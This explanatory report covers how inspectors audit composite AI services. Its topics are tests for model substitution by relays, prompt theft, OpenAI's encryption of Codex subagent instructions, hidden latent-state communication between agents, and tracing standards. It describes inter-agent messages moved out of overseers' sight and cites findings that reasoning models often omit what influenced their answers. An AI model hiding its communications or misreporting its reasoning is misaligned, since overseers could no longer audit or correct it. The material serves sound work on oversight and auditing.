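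A provider can also change a model's answer about its identity with one sentence of hidden instructions. Cai and colleagues told three of the models that they were LLaMA, from Meta, and the accuracy of the identity test fell sharply, although some models occasionally contradicted the instruction. Turley's assurance that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked has the same weakness, because users must rely on the system's own answer.

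*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies how a language model can take on another model's apparent identity when it continues a conversation the other began. According to the paper, a relay, a company that resells access to other companies' models, could use this to hide a substitution. The relay would let the advertised model write the opening, then switch to a cheaper model while keeping the earlier text in the history.

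### Comparing outputs statistically

Outsiders learned about ChatGPT's safety model from telemetry and about Fable 5's hidden safeguard from Anthropic's document. Without such evidence, an inspector can still compare a service's answers with answers known to come from the named model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a standard statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model and collects several answers from each. For every pair of answers to a prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token. Let A_ref be the average count for two reference answers, A_api the average for two answers from the service, and A_cross the average for one of each. The distance between the two sources is

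D = A_ref + A_api − 2 · A_cross.

If both sources run the same model in the same way, D should be close to zero, because an answer from the service should match a reference answer about as often as two reference answers match each other. To see how large D can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly draws both samples from the reference model, or shuffles the collected answers between the two groups, and calculates D each time.

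Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. They tried the test on models with watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, and on quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. The median *power*, the chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. Switches to a different model were easier to detect, and the test caught all of them except those within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four.

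They then audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed detectably from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A deviation doesn't prove that a provider was cheating, because the host might have quantized the model or implemented a setting wrongly. Some endpoints were further from the reference than a different model would have been. The test detects a difference but doesn't identify its cause, which the auditor has to find separately.

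Cai and colleagues studied how well such tests work against a provider who tries to evade them. They mixed answers from a full-precision model with answers from its quantized version. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized version, the test of Gao and colleagues flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest provider. This was a hard case, since a quantized copy differs from the original about as little as any substitute could. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style also failed to detect the quantized version, scoring around 50%, which is no better than chance. Earlier work with the same setup had reached about 98% on models from different families.

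Standard benchmarks are no better at detecting this kind of change. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantized version scored 77.84%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues found that the strongest software evidence came from *log probabilities*, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. These can reveal even quantization, but many providers withhold them, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison. The paper also discusses hardware that can prove which model ran.

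### How many questions a test needs

The difficulty of catching partial substitution follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the named model gets 80% of a set of questions right, the substitute gets 60%, and the auditor knows the 80% figure in advance. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. If p₀ is the expected score and p₁ the score under substitution, the number of questions needed is

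n = [ (1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two risks. If the provider swaps every request, p₁ is 0.60 and the auditor needs about 36 questions.

If the provider swaps only 5% of requests, the average score falls from 80% to 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 79%. Detecting this one-point fall takes about 12,700 questions, roughly 350 times as many as detecting a full swap. At a swap rate of 10% it takes about 3,200, and at 25% about 530. Halving the share of swapped requests roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

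Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected far fewer requests than that. If it had lowered scores by the same 20 points on 0.03% of requests, an auditor sending an ordinary mix of questions would have needed about 350 million of them. An auditor who knew the restricted topic and sent only questions that set off the filter would again have needed about 36. A provider can therefore make such an audit practical by publishing its list of restricted topics, even if it reveals nothing about how its filters work.

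### Newer tests for partial substitution

Average accuracy depends only on whether each answer was right, and substituted answers can go unnoticed among the genuine ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the named model would have been unlikely to write.

The auditor runs a copy of the named model and measures how surprising each token of a returned answer is to it. Surprise alone proves little, because honest hosts use different settings, and a higher temperature makes every answer more surprising. The method therefore compares the surprise with what the model itself would produce at temperature T. For an answer of L tokens, the score is

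z(T) = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²),

where s_t is the surprise of token t, H_t is the average surprise expected at that point, σ_t² is its variance, and both sums run over all L tokens. The auditor picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch come closest to cancelling out, which absorbs most differences in settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit for that count, the researchers ran the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and used the most lenient result.

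They tried this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, at 26 endpoints that they classed as honest from the hosts' documentation and a short check. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To simulate cheating, they mixed real answers from substitute models into the genuine ones. At a swap rate of 10%, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took up to eight minutes on one graphics card. Adapted versions of two older tests, including one by Gao and colleagues, detected no substitutions at this swap rate after the researchers calibrated them to allow the same range of honest settings.

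The results depend heavily on the substitute. With Qwen3.8-27B as the named model, hosts using their usual settings and 200 requests per audit, *API-TAIL* reports these chances of detection:

| Substitute | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
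| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same substitute model on two different hosts. When a quarter of requests went to the substitute, the test almost always caught it on one host and almost never on the other, so how a host runs a model can matter as much as which model it runs. An auditor who finds nothing has good evidence against a crude swap, but very little against an unannounced return to last year's release.

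Two other methods use questions with very short answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) asks models for a random number or a coin flip. Language models are bad at random choices, and each model has its own set of answers that it gives too often. These answers act as a fingerprint, and each sample needs only one token. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses questions with a fixed set of answers to estimate which substitute model a relay uses and how often.

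The auditor estimates the swap rate by finding the mixture of models that best fits the answers. If the named model picks the first of two options 90% of the time and a cheaper one picks it 10% of the time, then a relay that returns it 82% of the time fits a swap rate of 10%, because 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82. One question is not enough, since a substitute that picks the first option half the time would fit equally well at a swap rate of 20%. The auditor needs several questions on which the candidates differ in different ways. The method also assumes that the relay swaps a constant share of requests, but an operator who suspects an audit could vary that share.

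Most of these tests need trustworthy samples from the named model, and *API-TAIL* needs its weights. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the only source may be the company being audited. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to work within that limit, using only the reasoning summaries that some services display. It describes outside auditors as usually limited to a fixed interface, with no control over prompts or settings and no access to internal logs.

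These tests are also harder to apply to a product sold as a composite system, because they check whether the answers came from the named model, and a name like Fugu doesn't refer to a single model. The auditor would have to accept every model in the pool, in any proportion, and could at best detect a model from outside the pool. Even that would require a list of the pool's members. The auditor can still compare the product with an earlier version of itself, since Gao and colleagues point out that the reference answers can come from the same API at an earlier date. This would show that Fugu had changed, but not whether the cause was a new model, a retrained router or a different mix of requests.

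### Following the prompts

Identity tests examine a service's responses, so they cannot show who read the prompt on the way. A method reported in November 2026 addresses this. Between July and November, the industrial security firm Dragos seeded about two million prompts with unique web links and login credentials and watched for anyone using them. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* describes the results. OpenRouter forwards requests to many AI hosts, and *API-TAIL* also used it to reach its test endpoints.

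Each planted secret existed in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt. The earliest breach began in mid-July. Intruders used planted keys for Amazon's cloud service to make tens of thousands of calls. Some of the stolen prompts had been sent with a request for "Zero Data Retention", which means the host is not supposed to store them. Real customers' prompts passed through the same hosts, and the magazine considers it almost certain that someone copied those too.

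OpenRouter, which says the breach did not involve its own systems, removed three hosts. It also withdrew 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, from its zero-retention list until they pass a check. Neither company has named the three hosts, so customers who sent prompts through OpenRouter in those months depend on it to tell them whether they were affected.

If someone uses a password planted in a prompt, that proves a leak, but the method misses a thief who copies prompts without trying the passwords. It also doesn't identify the model, since a host can run the model it advertises and still let someone read the prompts. OpenRouter is adopting the method to check where hosts forward requests, which customers can't learn from the answers.

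## Reading what the components tell one another

Once an inspector knows which models took part in a run, the next step is to find out what they told each other. A single model may write out its reasoning, but it never has to explain a task to another model, as an orchestrator does. That explanation can be the most useful sentence in the record because it sets out what the subagent had to do.

### How OpenAI encrypted the instructions in Codex

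Until June 2026, developers who used OpenAI's coding tool Codex could read the instructions its main agent gave to subagents. For a large job, the main agent acts as orchestrator. It might have one subagent revise an interface and another write the tests, then combine the results. The models run on OpenAI's servers, while the client runs on the developer's own computer. The client is open source, and it edits files, runs commands and keeps a log of each session.

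On 5 June, OpenAI merged change #26210 into the public code. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), an essay on a personal website, shows the effect on a log entry that would once have read "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." The entry now contains only ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key. OpenAI's servers encrypt the main agent's instruction before sending it to the client on the developer's computer. The client stores the ciphertext and sends it back unchanged when it starts the subagent. Only OpenAI can decrypt it, and its servers do so before giving the subagent the plain text.

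The change covers three types of message, which Vaughan's blog post *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* lists by their names in the code. The main agent uses "spawn_agent" to create a subagent with a first task, "send_message" to write to an existing one, and "followup_task" to give it more work. In the log entry for each, the field that used to hold the text is now empty and a second field holds the ciphertext. Another change, on 14 July, also removed the tasks from the list of active agents.

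The encryption is part of MultiAgentV2, the second version of Codex's system for running several agents. The first version still keeps messages readable. On 14 July, Codex 0.144.4 made the second version mandatory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two larger models in that family, while the smallest, Luna, stayed on the first. Whether the older GPT-5.5 still uses encryption is less clear. For a time it used the new version even when developers had switched that version off. Vaughan lists it as encrypted, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that OpenAI has apparently moved it back to readable messages.

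Several developers also reported handoffs that failed because the system could not decrypt the instruction, sometimes when both agents used the same model. A developer who hits this error can see that the handoff failed but not what the main agent was trying to hand over.

### What developers could no longer diagnose

Developers could still see most of the log, including when a subagent started, which tools and commands it used, what those commands returned, what code it changed and what result it reported.

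Suppose a developer asks Codex to tidy up a project's tests, and a subagent deletes a data file that another program needs. The main agent may have told it to empty the whole folder, in which case the developer needs to limit what the main agent can delegate. Or the main agent may have told it to delete only unused files and the subagent misjudged which those were, in which case the subagent needs a better way to check whether a file is in use. The log now looks the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which fix is needed. A person or a program also can no longer screen the instruction before the subagent acts on it.

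Vaughan adds that developers can no longer trace spending to particular tasks or show that the delegated work followed company policy. He also thinks the developer's original request and the subagent's results often provide enough context for an audit. That is plausible for routine work, but it fails for the deleted file, where the dispute is over whether the subagent followed its instruction. An inspector who infers the instruction from the subagent's actions has to assume that the subagent followed it.

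Codex was already hiding the models' reasoning and the summary that replaces the early part of a long conversation, both of which reach the client as ciphertext. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that instructions are different, because reasoning leads to a model's own answer while an instruction sets another agent to work. The distinction is fair, but developers could see the instructions only because the job happened to be split between agents. If a single agent had decided to empty the folder, Codex would have hidden that decision with the rest of its reasoning. Encrypting the instructions removed an advantage the composite system had over a single model, and left developers about as well informed as if one agent had done everything.

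Developers can get around the encryption. The simplest way is to use Luna, a weaker model. A company can also restrict all its staff to models with readable messages. Or developers can do the orchestration themselves, by having one Codex session write its recommendation to a file and starting a second session with that file as its request. Anyone can then read every instruction, but the developer has to build and maintain the part that divides the work.

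Vaughan also suggests a small program that copies each instruction just before Codex carries it out, but warns that the program may capture only ciphertext. That seems likely, since OpenAI's servers encrypt the instructions before sending them to the client.

### The proposal for a readable copy

On 13 June, Ignat Remizov, the chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, asked OpenAI to restore the readable record. His request, *Regression*, is issue 28058 in Codex's public list of bugs and proposals. He writes that the change appears to affect versions after 0.137.0 that use MultiAgentV2.

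*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Remizov's proposal to OpenAI, which would keep the encryption and add a readable field to each message. The subagent would still receive its instruction as ciphertext, while the readable field would go into the local history and traces. Codex would reject any message whose readable field was empty and cap each message at 8 KiB, about 8,000 characters of English, to limit storage. Remizov built a working version in a copy of the Codex code. Vaughan reports that it lets the user choose between encrypted messages, encrypted messages with an audit copy, and plain text. It also shows the task in the parent's terminal window and labels each message in the subagent's history with its sender.

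Rejecting empty fields guarantees that a readable copy exists, but not that it matches the instruction the subagent received. The client cannot compare the two because it cannot decrypt the original. If the main agent writes the two fields separately, it could put a short paraphrase in the readable one and leave out the detail that caused the fault. OpenAI could solve this by having its servers produce both fields from the same text.

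### Why OpenAI may have done it

OpenAI gave no reason when it made the change, so the explanations come from outsiders. The most common is that the company wants to stop competitors from copying its models. A competitor could train a weaker model on a main agent's instructions, which show how a strong model breaks a problem into parts. The Decoder considers this credible, noting that observers had recently suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of training its GLM-5.2 model on output from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

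The Decoder finds a simpler explanation just as plausible. OpenAI's API already encrypts some intermediate data so that a customer's program can store it and send it back with the next request. This protects the customer's privacy because OpenAI does not have to store the plain text on its servers.

Privacy would explain why OpenAI encrypts the messages, but not why the developer gets no readable copy. The log already contains the developer's code and commands, and it is on the developer's own computer, so including readable instructions would not require OpenAI to store anything. A desire to stop others from copying the instructions explains this better, but it doesn't explain why Luna's instructions stayed readable, unless OpenAI considers a small model's instructions less worth copying.

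The effect of Remizov's proposal depends on why OpenAI encrypts the text. An audit copy on the developer's computer would sacrifice very little if OpenAI's concern is privacy, but it would defeat the purpose of the encryption if the concern is copying, because it contains the text a competitor would want. Vaughan's claim that the proposal would preserve whatever protection OpenAI is seeking therefore holds only if that protection is privacy.

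### The position in December 2026

OpenAI has released several new models since July and has kept the encryption in its API. Its current guide to running several agents covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out in November, and still describes the messages between agents as encrypted. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's announcements, lists no change to Codex from 27 October to 18 November that restores the readable instructions. The notes for version 0.168.0 do point developers to a setting that turns subagents off, which avoids hidden messages but also gives up the division of labour.

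Issue 28058 was still open on 27 July, according to Vaughan (2026). It had 27 interactions by then but no official response from OpenAI.

In an article on how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI says it keeps detailed logs "so we can understand and audit what the agent did".

### What other interfaces return

Developers who want to build their own multi-agent products, rather than use a finished tool like Codex, can use a feature of OpenAI's Responses API. Their program sends one request, and a main agent called "/root" can create subagents, which can create more. All the agents use the same model, so there is little doubt about which model answered.

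The records show how the agents are connected, but not what they tell one another. In the example in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the response shows that "/root" created a subagent called "agent_a", which later sent a message back. Each message lists its sender and recipient, but the content is encrypted in both directions. An inspector can still draw the whole tree of agents and use the order of events to rule out some explanations. For example, if one subagent finished before another had reported, the first cannot have used the second's findings. The sample code also prints text that subagents write, labelled with their names, so their output is not completely hidden.

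When a developer switches this feature on, OpenAI's API also can't return the reasoning summary it can usually provide for a single agent. The composite system is therefore harder to follow, because the developer can read neither the messages between the agents nor a summary of how each one reasoned.

OpenAI's later Agents API, which runs a whole session on the customer's behalf, is more open. A developer can retrieve the saved history of each subagent and look up which agent ran any command in the session. In the case of the deleted file, the lookup would identify the subagent, and its history might show what it had been trying to do. However, according to OpenAI's guide, records of coordination can omit what the agents wrote, text between agents appears only "when available", and the stream of events is not a full transcript.

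OpenAI presents the open-source code beneath the Agents API as a way for developers to see its core logic. Open code helps an inspector understand how the system passes messages, but it can't show what a particular message contains. This was true of Codex, even though it was open source throughout.

xAI returns less. Its multi-agent version of the Grok model sets either four or sixteen agents to work on a question, and a leader combines their findings. According to xAI's *Multi Agent*, as the documentation stood in June 2026, customers receive only the leader's tool calls and final answer. A customer can ask for the other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs, but these arrive encrypted. Their purpose is to let the agents resume the conversation later.

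xAI charges for the tokens and tool calls of all the agents, including the hidden ones. The bill therefore provides a little evidence, as it does with Fugu. If it lists 60 web searches and the leader's record shows 8, the other agents made 52. The customer can't see what they searched for, or whether the leader ignored a source that contradicted its answer.

| Interface | Text of the messages | What the subagents did |
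|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra | Encrypted instructions | Readable commands, code changes and results |
| OpenAI's Responses API | Encrypted, with sender and recipient labelled | Tool calls labelled by agent |
| OpenAI's Agents API | Sometimes available | A saved history for each subagent |
| xAI's multi-agent Grok | Not returned, or encrypted | Not returned, or encrypted; included in the bill |

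### Agents that belong to different companies

In all these products, one company runs every agent and could show the customer more. When agents belong to different companies, often nobody can see the whole exchange. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 to give such agents a common format for communicating. For example, a company's travel-booking agent can use it to ask an airline's agent to change a ticket. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do, and the agents then exchange tasks, messages and results.

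A2A treats agents as opaque by design. An agent does not have to reveal its reasoning, plans or tools, and may itself be a composite system. This opacity lets the airline rebuild its agent without breaking anyone else's, which is much like the reason Parnas gave for hiding a module's internals. It also lets companies cooperate without giving away trade secrets.

What an inspector can see here is almost the reverse of what they can see in Codex. A Codex developer can see what the subagent did but not what the main agent told it to do. The owner of the travel agent can record every message between the two agents but can't see what the airline's agent did with the request. If the ticket comes back with the wrong date, the owner can at least check whether the request had the right one, and so tell which company has to look further. A single model has no comparable boundary where an inspector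 could make this check.

The owner may still be unable to prove it to anyone else. Chapman, in a proposal for extending such protocols, points out that they protect the connection and check who is calling but leave no proof of what the other side said, so the airline could claim that the log is wrong. Chapman wants each agent to digitally sign its messages and attach an expiry date and the purposes for which the recipient may use them. Under the plan, which Chapman has submitted as an Internet-Draft, the agents would exchange the signed messages in encrypted sessions. The recipient could keep each message as proof, but outsiders could not read it. Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one is not a standard, but it illustrates how agents could encrypt their messages and still keep a record of them.

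### When there is no text to read

If models encrypt the text they send one another, somebody could still decrypt it. Models can also communicate without text, by passing one another the numbers they compute internally.

Text carries little of what a language model computes. At each step the model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and uses it to choose one token. If the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, each choice conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2). A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that is surely redundant, but a model that communicates in words discards nearly all of it, and writing the words one at a time is slow.

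Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect two different models directly. As a model reads a text, it stores numbers for every token in a "key-value cache", which it consults when it writes. In the new method both models read the question, and a small trained network translates the first model's cache into a form the second can use. The network then merges the translation into the second model's own cache. In simplified form, the second model's cache at layer l becomes

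C_l + g_l · F_l(C_l, S_l),

where C_l is its original cache, S_l is the first model's cache, F_l is the translating network and g_l is a learned switch that turns the transfer on or off for that layer. The second model then answers as if it had made all these notes itself. On average, this was roughly 3 to 5% more accurate than letting the first model write to the second in words, and at least twice as fast.

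In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend this to a whole team of agents. Each agent reasons by feeding its hidden state back in as its next input, without choosing a token, and then passes its cache to the next agent. Only the last agent produces text. The method needs no extra training because the agents are copies of the same model and share an internal format. Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, it was up to 14.6% more accurate than the systems it was compared with. It also used 71 to 84% fewer output tokens than teams that exchanged text, and ran about four times as fast.

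An inspector of such a team could read the question and the final answer, but nothing in between. If a planning agent misunderstood the question, no sentence would show it. The record is also harder to keep. For Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, the cache takes up 147,456 bytes per token (36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers per head × 2 for keys and values × 2 bytes per number). The cache for a single token would be 18 times Remizov's 8 KiB limit.

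An inspector with access to the system could still save a cache, replace it with one from a different question and see whether the answer changes. They could also ask the receiving model to put what it received into words, but they would have no original text to check the translation against. Researchers have similar options for studying the inside of a single model, so in this respect a team that communicates through internal states is like a single large model. The company that runs it understands the messages no better than its customers do.

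For now, this affects a limited range of systems, because both methods need direct access to the models' internals. A company like Sakana, which rents most of its models through APIs, can't use them on those models. A company that runs its own models could, and would save time and money. A rule that required providers to keep messages readable would therefore make them give up those savings, which these experiments begin to measure.

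### How far to trust a readable message

Even when an inspector can read every message, the messages may not explain the result, because a subagent can act on information they don't contain. In OpenAI's Responses API, the main agent can pass a subagent some or all of the earlier conversation along with the task, and OpenAI adds standing instructions, whose wording it publishes. In the Agents API, all the agents share the same files, so one agent can influence another by leaving a note or changing a document, without sending a message. If a subagent told to "check the figures" does something strange, the cause may be a file that another agent edited earlier.

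A message can also be wrong. In Fugu Ultra's server build, the first model's reachability check gave a mistaken result, and an inspector who had read only that model's report would have believed it. When a subagent tells the orchestrator that all tests passed, the inspector needs the test output to know whether they did.

It is harder still to tell from a message why a model wrote it. The best evidence comes from single models. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and, when a model changed its answer to match the hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These are old models, and the study did not look at messages between agents. But an orchestrator's explanation of why it asked for a file to be deleted could be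 incomplete in the same way.

An orchestrator's instruction to a subagent is still better evidence than a model's explanation of its own answer, because a model can reach an answer without using the reasoning it writes down. A subagent that receives only a message, and has no other source such as shared files or a copied conversation, has to get its task from that message. The inspector can therefore treat the instruction as a real cause of what the subagent did, while remaining doubtful about the orchestrator's motives.

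The inspector can test how much an instruction mattered by changing it. In the case of the deleted file, they could restore the folder, change "empty the folder" to "delete only unused files" and run the subagent again several times. If it now leaves the file alone, the original instruction probably caused the deletion. If it deletes the file just as often, the cause is the subagent or something else it received. A Codex developer whose messages are encrypted cannot run this test, because they can neither read nor edit the original instruction. They can only write their own instruction and guess how close it is to the original.

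## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed

An inspector can read a message, or test a changed version of it, only if someone saved the original. A single model's saved conversation records nearly the whole run, but each component of a composite system receives only part of the information in a run. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a subagent that reads a customer's full order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens the main agent needs. If that summary is wrong, a log of the main agent's conversation contains the mistake but not the order history needed to detect it.

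### How a trace is made

Engineers met this problem long before language models, on websites where one click sets off calls to many programs. Their solution is the *trace*, a linked record of all the steps taken to answer one request. Each step's entry is called a *span*.

The first program to receive a request generates a random number that identifies the trace, and opens a span for the whole request. When a component calls another, it passes on the trace's number and the number of its own span. The called component opens a new span and records in it the trace's number and the caller's span as its parent. When it finishes, it adds the end time and the output and sends the span to a store. Anyone with access to the store can collect every span with the same trace number and arrange them as a tree. For a model call, a full span also contains the exact model version, the instructions, the input,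 any tool calls and the cost.

According to Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, the developer's program passes the numbers to the agent in a setting called TRACEPARENT, and the agent passes them to the commands it runs. A subagent's spans appear under the tool call that started it, so the whole chain of delegation forms one trace.

The chain breaks at any component that doesn't pass the numbers on. For example, a deployer's trace of a call to Sakana's Fugu has one span, however many models worked on the call, because the deployer's software can't open spans inside Sakana's system.

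### A worked trace

Suppose someone asks a company's assistant, "How much notice must we give to end the Hartley contract?" The right answer is 90 days, because a 2025 amendment replaced the original 60. A router picks an orchestrator, which gives two subagents the same instruction so a checker can compare their answers. The assistant replies "60 days". In the record of this run, letters stand for models, times are in seconds and costs are in cents.

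| Span | Parent | Step | Model version | Input | Output | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Whole request | | The question | "60 days" | 0.0–7.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | Router | R 1.2 | The question | "Use K" | 0.0–0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | Orchestrator | K 4.1 | The question | "60 days" | 0.1–7.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3 | Subagent A | M 2.0 | "Find the notice period in the Hartley contract" | "60 days" | 1.2–5.0 | 0.6 |
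| 5 | 3 | Subagent B | N 1.3 | "Find the notice period in the Hartley contract" | "60 days" | 1.2–5.3 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 4 | Document search | | "Hartley notice period" | 2023 contract: "60 days' notice" | 2.0–2.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | Document search | | "Hartley notice period" | 2025 amendment: "for 60 days, read 90 days" | 2.1–2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | Checker | M 2.0 | "60 days" and "60 days" | "The answers agree" | 5.4–6.2 | 0.4 |

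Two separate faults happened to produce the same wrong answer. Subagent A reported its document correctly, but the search had retrieved it from an outdated copy of the company's files. Subagent B received the amendment but reported the old figure. The checker received only the two answers, so it could not detect either fault. The company needs to repair the search, test model N on amendments and give the checker the documents.

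If the company deletes the message text, every step still appears to have succeeded at a normal speed and cost. An inspector can see that both subagents searched but not what they found, so they can't tell whether "60 days" came from a bad document, a misreading or a bad instruction.

If the trace includes the text but not the model versions, the inspector can see that subagent B misread the amendment, but not which model it was running. If N 1.3 had replaced N 1.2 a week earlier, nobody could tell from the trace whether the update caused the error or which other answers need checking.

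Deleting only the parent links turns the tree into a list. The searches used the same words at almost the same time, while both subagents were running, so the inspector can't use wording or timing to tell which subagent ran which search. One subagent had the amendment and misreported it, but the inspector no longer knows whether to suspect model M or model N. This question would not arise with a single model, because only that model could have read the document.

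### What OpenTelemetry leaves optional

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for traces, so that spans from different companies' software are compatible. Ordinary tracing already had spans for web requests and database queries but, as Greptime (2026) points out, none for calling an agent. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add spans for this. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. The table gives the status of the main fields in both documents as of spring 2026.

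| Field | Status |
|---|---|
| Type of operation; provider | Required |
| Model requested; name and version of the agent; conversation number | Required when available |
| Model that answered; token counts; temperature | Recommended |
| Instructions; messages in and out; tool arguments and results | Off unless someone turns them on |

The provider field identifies the provider as well as the software can, and OpenTelemetry warns that it may differ from the company whose model actually ran. Another field should hold the exact name of the model that answered, if the software has it, but a program that calls Fugu does not have that name.

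By default, then, a trace records roughly what the Hartley trace would contain without its text. It keeps parent links, because they are part of the general trace format, and usually model names. A developer who wants the text can record it in the spans or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry suggests the first option for testing and recommends the second for large or sensitive systems in daily use.

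The conventions are still in development, so names and fields can change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, they now have their own repository. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, advises developers to adopt them without assuming that the names are final. In October, Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, judged the conventions fairly mature for single model calls but less so for how several agents work together. Fngi also warned that when a software update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name can lose part of its data without showing an error.

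Companies are adopting the conventions anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that lets customers export traces of model calls, tool use and agent turns from its developer platform, according to its *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026). OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* reports that GitHub's Copilot exports traces from the code editor VS Code, while OpenAI's Codex exports log entries and totals. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes how customers can retrieve every step of an agent's session, including messages and model calls. So a provider can sell a composite system as one product and still give the customer its trace.

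### What operators have learned

*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, April 2026) describes Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, on which one request can set off three to five model calls. Salesforce's engineers found that monitoring each model separately was not enough, because a model could stay within its own time limit and still make the agent's answer late.

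After a quiet period, the models in one Salesforce pipeline (a set arrangement of components) had to start up again. The model that prepared text for searching took about 30 seconds, a classifier took 20 and a dialogue model took 150. The engineers expected a wait of 150 seconds, the time of the slowest model, but users waited about 180 because the dialogue model needed the search model's results before it could answer. No single model's figures showed the total wait. Salesforce now measures the time for the whole response and breaks it down by component. It cut the wait to about 65 seconds by starting the models together.

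Costs were just as hard to assign, because when five types of agent shared a model, the bill didn't show which type was expensive. Salesforce added the number of the originating pipeline to the record of each call to add up costs by type of agent.

Teams also benefited from being able to replace one model without changing the others. Prasad reports that this cut the average cycle for improving a model from two or three weeks to two or three days, though another passage of the paper puts the new figure at hours. It also makes careful records more necessary, because two customers may get different versions of a component on the same day. Records are also needed when a component fails. If the tool that queries databases breaks down, the agent can reason from text instead. The customer still gets an answer, and only a trace can show that the agent produced it without the tool.

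The study is a company's account of its own product, and it mostly concerns speed and cost, which timings and totals can explain. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) deals with poor answers. In that system, a lead agent sends several subagents to search in parallel. Users complained that the system was "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not tell whether the agents had written bad queries, picked poor sources or run into broken tools. Runs differed even with identical prompts, so repeating a question did little to help. Full tracing let the team find the causes and fix them systematically, although Anthropic doesn't report how many faults it found this way.

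To protect privacy, Anthropic also monitors the patterns of its agents' decisions without reading individual conversations. A trace with no text in it can expose some faults, such as the 50 subagents that early versions of the system sometimes created for a simple question. It would not show that an agent had misread a contract, because the structure of the run would look normal.

OpenAI's security staff also use Codex logs to investigate security alerts. A computer's security software can report that a program started or a file changed, but not why. According to OpenAI's account of running Codex, the logs add the user's request, the approvals, the tool results and any blocked network connections. An AI agent reads these logs and tells the staff whether it thinks the event was expected, a harmless mistake or a real threat. A month later, OpenAI's encryption of the instructions to subagents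 made that part of the explanation unreadable in customers' own logs.

### Why a full record may not give the same run twice

An inspector with a complete trace can still fail to reproduce the run, because language models choose tokens partly at random. Callers can set a *seed*, a starting number for the random choices, on some models, but OpenTelemetry describes this field only as making the same result "more likely". If each of the five steps that a model carried out in the Hartley run had a 90% chance of giving the same output from the same input, the whole run would repeat 59% of the time (0.9^5), compared with 90% for a single model answering in one step.

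The systems a run depends on also change. A document search gives new results after someone updates the files, and a router may pick a different model when one is busy. The original model may also be gone. UiPath (2026), which sells software for building agents, announced in February that Claude Sonnet 3.5 would no longer be available and that agents using it would automatically move to Sonnet 4.5. A trace from January could correctly record the old version, but a customer could no longer run that version on UiPath.

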